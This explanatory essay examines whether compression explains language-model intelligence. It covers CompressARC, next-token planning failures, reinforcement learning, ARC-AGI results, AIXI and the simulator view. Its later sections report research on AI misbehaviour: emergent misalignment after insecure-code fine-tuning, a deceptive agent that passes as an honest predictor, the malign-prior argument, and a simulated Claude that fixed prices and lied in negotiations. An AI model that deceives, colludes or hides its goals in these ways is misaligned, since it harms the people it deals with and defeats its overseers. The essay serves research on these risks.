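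Liao and Gu conclude that lossless compression is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". They also trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on each puzzle's example pairs, and it solved only 0.75 per cent of the puzzles. CompressARC's success therefore can't come from the data alone. However, the two systems differ in design and objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much compression contributed. Critics can attribute the difference in scores to CompressARC's built-in knowledge, which counts against a system under Chollet's definition of intelligence. They can also point out that a brute-force search over rules, which involves no learning, solved 40 per cent of a different set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

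CompressARC's descriptions are also long if the weights are counted. At 16 bits each, the 76,000 weights take 1.2 million bits, while five uncompressed grids of 30 by 30 cells take at most about 15,000. Liao and Gu's training objective leaves out the bits needed for the weights. It also puts more emphasis on errors on the known grids than on the bits for z, because this worked better. CompressARC therefore minimises a quantity related to the length of a full description, rather than the length itself.

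The result supports Rae and Sutskever's shared assumption that a short description can generalise from very little data. It is not evidence that next-token pretraining finds such descriptions. Liao and Gu present their method as an alternative to pretraining.

### Can next-token training prevent planning?

CompressARC fits all the known grids of a puzzle together, whereas a language model learns to predict text from left to right. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that training a network this way can prevent it from learning to plan, even when a simple solution exists.

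A more familiar objection is that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer will contain an error about 87 per cent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't rely on this objection, because a program that checks the answer and backtracks could correct these errors if the model predicts well at each step. They also accept that a good enough next-token predictor can represent any distribution of texts, but they ask whether training will find it.

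Their test uses a map with several paths leading out from one starting point, such as:

- 7 → 55 → 8 → 93
- 7 → 12 → 31 → 40
- 7 → 26 → 64 → 19

The input lists the nine links in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 93. The model then has to write the path 7, 55, 8, 93. An easy method is to work backwards from the goal. The link into 93 comes from 8, the link into 8 from 55, and the link into 55 from 7.

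During training, though, the model always sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When it has to predict 8, it has already seen 55, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 55. It can find 93 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

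Only the choice of 55 requires planning. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the later tokens no longer provide feedback that could teach it to work backwards. It would have to learn the whole method from its success or failure on that one token, and getting only some of the steps right would not lower the loss. If each of three steps had ten possible operations, only one combination in 1,000 would work. With ten steps, it would be one in ten billion.

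Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 such maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. With d paths to choose from, the networks picked the right one about 1/d of the time, no better than chance. The result was the same for a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. When given a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. But networks trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, learned the task even without pretraining.

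With the shortcut, encoding 8 and 93 takes almost no bits, but choosing among the three paths takes log2(3), or 1.58 bits. Working backwards would save those 1.58 bits on every new map, or about 317,000 bits over 200,000 maps. A short program for tracing paths would take far fewer bits, so an ideal compressor would plan. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that the best compression requires planning. But it shows that gradient descent can miss a short program that the network can represent, which supports the critics' doubts about treating training as a search for short programs.

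Researchers have since found several ways around the failure. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) replaces left-to-right prediction with an objective that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, which encourages a network to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier part of the answer during training. This worked on some easier maps, but on most maps the networks could not fit the training data, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method was inconsistent. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary next-token training but adds a subgoal, a later point on the path, to the training text. Networks trained this way solved longer planning problems. This is the most useful reply for the compression argument because it changes only the data.

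How much the failure matters for pretraining depends on how often ordinary text resembles these maps. Many texts give the working before the conclusion, and Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that networks can learn multi-step tasks when the training text shows each step. A model that first wrote "93, 8, 55" could easily solve the example above. The taxi network trained on shortest routes also usually found the shortest route, but it always used the same map, whereas these networks get a new map each time.

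Stories may be a harder case. A novelist often decides how a conflict will end before writing the scene that starts it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model would learn to resolve conflicts but set them up badly, though they admit this is difficult to test. If so, a model could learn to name the culprit in Sutskever's detective novel from the clues and still be poor at planting clues.

### What reinforcement learning adds

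Current reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. Researchers have tested whether the base models could solve the same problems before this training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, such as a point for each correct answer to a maths problem. They let each model answer a problem k times and counted the problem as solved if at least one answer was right. A large k shows whether a solution is within a model's reach at all. In a made-up example with two problems, the results might look like this:

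| | Before, 1 attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After, 1 attempt | After, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 99% | 60% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 96% | 30% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model much better at a single attempt, but problem B is now out of reach.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the success rate at one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's answers to 25 hard school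 problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses explain little of the pattern.

They also checked what probability a base model gave to answers written by its trained version. These answers were among those the base model was most likely to write itself, so it could already encode them in few bits. This check covered only two problems, with 16 answers each.

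The change can also be measured in bits. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of a correct answer from 1/256 to 1/2, it saves 7 bits on the whole answer. Encoding one particular 1,000-token solution with an untrained model and a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 15,600 bits. The comparison is rough because many different solutions can be correct, but it suggests that most of the narrowing down of what to write happens in pretraining. Still, a 7-bit improvement takes the model from almost always failing to succeeding half the time, and someone who can't check 256 answers would reasonably call this a new ability.

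Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models and left open whether longer training could teach a model to solve problems its base model can't. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, tested this by training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some problems on which the base model failed even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore hold only for the training runs they examined.

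Even then, reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. In several of their experiments, Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem in each round. If a model is right 2 per cent of the time, at least one of the eight answers will be correct in about 15 per cent of rounds. If it is right once in a million attempts, there will almost never be a correct answer to reward. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game of Go, but a random string of tokens almost never proves a theorem. Pretraining makes the model right often enough on some problems for reinforcement learning to work, and reinforcement learning may then extend this to other problems step by step.

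By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which is training on a stronger model's written reasoning, helped at both small and large k. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model. This kind of distillation is next-token training, so next-token training can add new ways of reasoning when the text contains them. The result fits the compression argument but leaves open where the stronger model's reasoning came from.

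### Current scores on ARC-AGI

Several predictions about the limits of language models have proved wrong. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent on the original ARC-AGI in 2024, and frontier systems passed 90 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

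*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets it keep notes as it plays. It scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) reported that a newer version was the first to score 100 per cent. That score is comparable only with scores from the same harness.

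These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't work out new rules. They don't show that compression is responsible, because the systems were also trained with reinforcement learning and use a great deal of computation to solve each problem. The effect of the harness is another reason not to credit any one stage. At medium reasoning effort, the same model scored 38.6 per cent with one harness and 98.4 per cent with the other, although its weights, and so what it had learned from compressing text, were identical. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

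The amount of computation also varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that on one puzzle from the original ARC-AGI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Advocates of compression can point to how Astra plays unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize, it turned them into "compact symbolic world models", writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. This resembles CompressARC's search for a short description of one puzzle, except that Astra searches through written reasoning instead of by adjusting weights. Astra may have learned to look for short rules during pretraining, but it may also have learned this through reinforcement learning, since finding a game's rules helps to win it.

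The benchmark may favour this approach because people designed each puzzle and game around rules that a player can discover, so each has a short description. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that these closed, deterministic environments leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. Many real problems have no short rule that a solver could find from a few examples.

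### Sutskever's later statements

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to train on. This limit on the supply of data is compatible with his 2023 argument, which concerns how much help a learner can get from a given collection of data. Even a compressor with no regret would stop improving once it had extracted everything useful from that collection.

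Sutskever's remark of November 2025, that models generalise dramatically worse than people, is harder to reconcile with the argument. A large language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read. If it were close to an ideal compressor, that text should let it learn many new tasks from fewer examples than a person needs. If it needs more, this may be because people start with useful knowledge from evolution. He thought this plausible for abilities such as sight and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

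In the terms of Sutskever's 2023 talk, this means current models still have large regret. The inequalities about the shortest program remain true because they do not depend on how well gradient descent works. But he had also expected larger networks to have less regret, and a persistent gap between models and people suggests that making networks larger has not brought them close to the ideal. In his later statements, Sutskever does not withdraw the argument, but they make it a weaker guide to what pretraining achieves in practice.

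Astra's results came ten months after the second statement and complicate it. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Sutskever had said that models lacked this kind of efficiency, though a count of actions leaves out Astra's earlier training and the computation it uses on each move.

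## What compression implies about a model's goals

Rae and Sutskever offer reasons why a model might acquire abilities such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. These abilities are useful for almost any purpose, good or bad, and it is a separate question whether the arguments also imply anything about what the model will use them for. In AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, the ability to predict implies nothing about goals, because the two are separate parts of the design.

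### Prediction and reward in AIXI

AIXI interacts with its environment in turns. On each turn it takes an action and receives an input, part of which is a number called the reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats the unknown environment as a program q that turns actions into inputs. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its inputs so far, and then takes

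next action = arg max_y max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and p is a policy that takes action y now. V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect, up to some time limit, if q were the real environment. ("Arg max" means the y for which the rest is largest.)

| Part of the formula | Its job |
|---|---|
| Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)), over programs that fit the past | predicts, giving a program half the weight for each extra bit |
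| V(p, q) and the two maxima | chooses the action with the highest expected reward |

AIXI cannot be computed, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a practical approximation with the same two parts. One part predicts what will follow each action, and the other picks the action by randomly searching through possible futures.

The separation is not quite complete in Hutter's original version. The reward is part of the input, so the programs have to predict it too, and a different reward would give them different data to fit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) removes this complication by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the agent's whole history, while leaving the weights on the programs unchanged. Continuous means, roughly, that the very distant future matters very little.

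Suppose two programs fit an agent's past observations. The 10-bit program implies that the left button lights a red lamp and the right button a green one, and the 12-bit program implies the opposite. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the left button lighting the red lamp. With these same predictions, the agent presses left if it values red light and right if it values green light.

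Another example shows that predictions alone don't determine which action an agent prefers. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything. Each turn's reward counts half as much as the previous turn's. If the ending itself is worth 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. An agent with the same beliefs that valued the ending at more than 1/3 would prefer the risk.

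Good prediction doesn't guarantee successful action either. Hutter bounds how much worse his universal predictor can do than one that knows the true source of the data, and the bound depends on the source's complexity. No such bound holds for agents. In his example, an agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which action leads to which.

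A base model corresponds to AIXI's predictor alone. It usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities rather than choosing tokens for their consequences. Developers could start from the same base model and reward either accurate answers or flattering ones. But a neural network has no separate place for the reward, as AIXI does. Post-training changes the same weights that make the predictions, so what the network learned in order to predict may affect the goals it ends up with.

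### The aims of the people who wrote the text

Knowing whether a writer wants to persuade, complain or sell something makes the next words easier to predict. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced a text, including beliefs and goals. These inferences then influence what the model writes, just as a person's intentions influence their language. He makes the claim only in a narrow sense, and calls the models of the time error-prone.

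The training pressure to infer a writer's aims can be measured in bits. Suppose a tenant's letter has two equally likely aims, to recover a deposit or to stay on good terms with the landlord. A sentence in the letter is eight times as likely under the first aim, so the probability of that aim rises to 8/9. If the next word has probability 0.4 under the first aim and 0.05 under the second, a model that has made this inference needs 1.47 bits to encode the word, while a model that still treats the aims as equally likely needs 2.15.

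Researchers had long distinguished agents, which pursue goals unprompted, from genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. According to *janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" (2022) that GPT is instead a simulator. A simulator can produce text from an agent, genie or oracle character without being any of these itself.

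A simulator without goals could still be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, considers using a predictor to obtain plans for reducing the risks of AI. One danger is that the predicted author of such a plan is a malign AI. Asking for more impressive text increases this danger, because such text is rarer and an AI may be more likely than a person to write it. Suppose the predictor estimates that 1 per cent of plans come from an AI, and that an AI is 50 times as likely as a person to write a brilliant one. The probability that an AI wrote a given brilliant plan is then about 34 per cent. More accurate prediction doesn't help, since the predictor may be right that an AI would have written the plan.

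### Representing, imitating and having a goal

A model processing a swindler's emails can represent the swindler's goal, meaning that its internal activity encodes that the writer wants money. It can also imitate the swindler if someone asks for the next email. It would have the goal only if it also pursued money in other settings and found another method when one failed. Pretraining rewards representing the goal, and imitation follows when the model generates text, but nothing in the loss rewards having the goal. Yudkowsky's comparison with an actor, who can reproduce a person's mistakes without being prone to them, also applies to motives.

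A model with access to an email account could defraud someone while only imitating a swindler. Whether it is imitating or pursuing its own goal matters less to the victim than to anyone predicting what the model will do next, because an imitation, unlike a goal, should stop when the context changes.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea of simulated characters to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, without attributing them to the network. They are unsure whether this explains all of a model's behaviour. At one extreme of the possibilities they consider, the network has alien goals of its own and only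 plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like the laws of physics, which govern what people do but have no goals.

In one example, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal evidently came from stories. Fiction and essays about dangerous AI often use it, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. The model had a representation of how such an AI talks and imitated it when the context fit.

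Another experiment found something closer to a preference. The researchers wrote a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide between a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and a request to help poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It was writing the user's words, so it was not simply speaking as the Assistant. Pretraining alone did not produce this preference, because across 50 versions of the test the post-trained model favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

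Yet outside chats, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues removed the usual chat formatting from a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were text from a data file. They take this as evidence against the view that the network has strong goals of its own.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

If post-training selects from characters that a network has already learned, a small amount of training could change its behaviour widely. Betley and colleagues came across such a case, now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

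Another model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is probably fairer. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The last result is the most informative, because the code was nearly the same and only its apparent purpose had changed.

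Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write the training examples. Suppose a network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. A careful programmer adds a security hole nobody asked for in 1 per cent of programs, and a malicious one does so in 50 per cent. One such program changes the odds to 99 to 50, and a second raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 96 per cent. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it, so the odds stay the same.

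Taken literally, this calculation implies that after 6,000 examples the network should be practically certain that the Assistant is malicious, yet most answers were still acceptable. This may be partly because other characters, such as a sarcastic one, also fit the examples, and because a malicious character may behave well much of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as this kind of inference.

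Studies of network activity support a looser version. According to Marks and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it improved the model's behaviour.

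Nadaf tested for such a structure in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. He described the speaker to the model as either reckless or careful, had it read the same answers in both cases, and recorded how its activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these patterns during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking random patterns of the same size had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

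The model in this experiment had already been through ordinary post-training, so the patterns might not come from pretraining. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original result's striking contrast between insecure and educational code examples. When he trained the same model on code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after the insecure examples and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational ones.

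Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They collected 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each was from the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions farther from the training examples tended to be less affected. Models merely told to be evil showed no consistent trend. The correlations overstate how strong the relationship is for single questions, because they use averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest.

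Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. In another test, Li and colleagues removed the pattern associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, which lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the corresponding pattern from a model trained on insecure code instead raised that model's rate to 15.3 per cent. If both kinds of training had activated the same persona, both removals should have lowered the rate.

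These results fit much better with a network that reuses several learned traits, and applies them most strongly in contexts like its training examples, than with one that makes a single switch from good to evil. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning also makes the characters a model can play cruder and less distinct.

### Why a broad change might be the shorter one

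A preference for short descriptions could explain why the change spreads beyond code. Suppose a network already stores 1,024 kinds of character, so that naming one takes 10 bits. "The Assistant is malicious" takes 10 bits. "The Assistant is malicious when it writes code and otherwise as before" takes more, perhaps 30, because the exception has to be described too. If every training example is code, the exception doesn't help predict the examples, so the broad description is shorter overall. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data would change this, because the exception would help predict them.

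The same reasoning applies to bad examples from several subjects. Narrow rules for four subjects, at 30 bits each, would take 120 bits, while the single broad rule would still take 10. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment. The increase was larger than he could explain by adding up separately trained changes and allowing for the greater variety of the data.

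Other support is indirect. Li and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters because this is a simple way to fit the examples, and compare it to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different purposes. The comparison makes the idea plausible but doesn't test it. Gradient descent doesn't always find simple solutions. For example, DeMoss and colleagues trained networks that memorised their examples and never generalised.

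Nadaf tested a related prediction and did not confirm it. The prediction was that the loss would stay nearly flat when the weights moved in directions that change the Assistant's character. The loss rose as it does around any ordinary minimum, and about seven times as steeply as in a random comparison set. This rules out a change that has no effect on the loss, but leaves open whether the broad change takes fewer bits to describe than the narrow one.

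Neither Marks and colleagues, nor Li and colleagues, nor Nadaf measured that directly. A direct test could train one model to be harmful only in code and another to be harmful generally, until both fit the same examples of insecure code equally well, and then compare how far each model's weight changes can be compressed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions an account in which fine-tuning "releases" harmful capabilities that were compressed in the weights. That account concerns where the harmful behaviour comes from, and using it to explain why the behaviour is broad would require the same kind of measurement.

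### Agents inside an ideal predictor

A more speculative worry is that the best compressor could contain agents. The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, the idealised predictor on which AIXI is based. The prior assigns each string the total weight of all the programs that produce it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* credits the argument to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

Some short programs simulate whole universes, because a universe can have short laws even if it contains a great deal. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of them and realise that someone elsewhere is basing decisions on the prior. They could then make their universe output the right data until that person trusted it, and then output whatever served their own purposes. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the correct explanation of the data, it would have 1,024 times as much weight in the prior.

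The main reply, made by a participant in the forum discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that these beings would need to understand the prior well enough to control it, while having far less computing power than is needed to use it. Another participant answers that such gaps are common, since most problems can be solved by both slow and fast methods. The dispute remains open for the ideal predictor, but it has little direct bearing on today's language models, because a transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token and cannot simulate a universe in which life evolves.

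A weaker version of the argument applies to real networks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists as one risk that a model that looks like a predictor is really a deceptive agent. Such an agent could predict the training text accurately because doing so served its goals. If it gave every token the same probability as an honest predictor, the two would have the same loss, and we couldn't tell them apart by measuring code length on that text.

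### Evidence about conduct

If the compression argument is sound, a model that predicts varied text well enough should be competent at many things, including understanding what people want. It should also be able to continue text written by someone who wants something terrible. Its compression score, measured in bits per character, would not indicate whether its developers had led it to act like that person or like someone with better goals.

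The content of the pretraining text may still affect how a model behaves after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. Two base models could therefore compress a test text equally well but produce assistants that behave differently, because the base models had learned different things about how an AI behaves.

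Developers have to look beyond compression for evidence of how a model will behave, for example by testing it in situations unlike its training. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This took some skill, which compression may help explain, but only the simulation showed that the model would use it that way.
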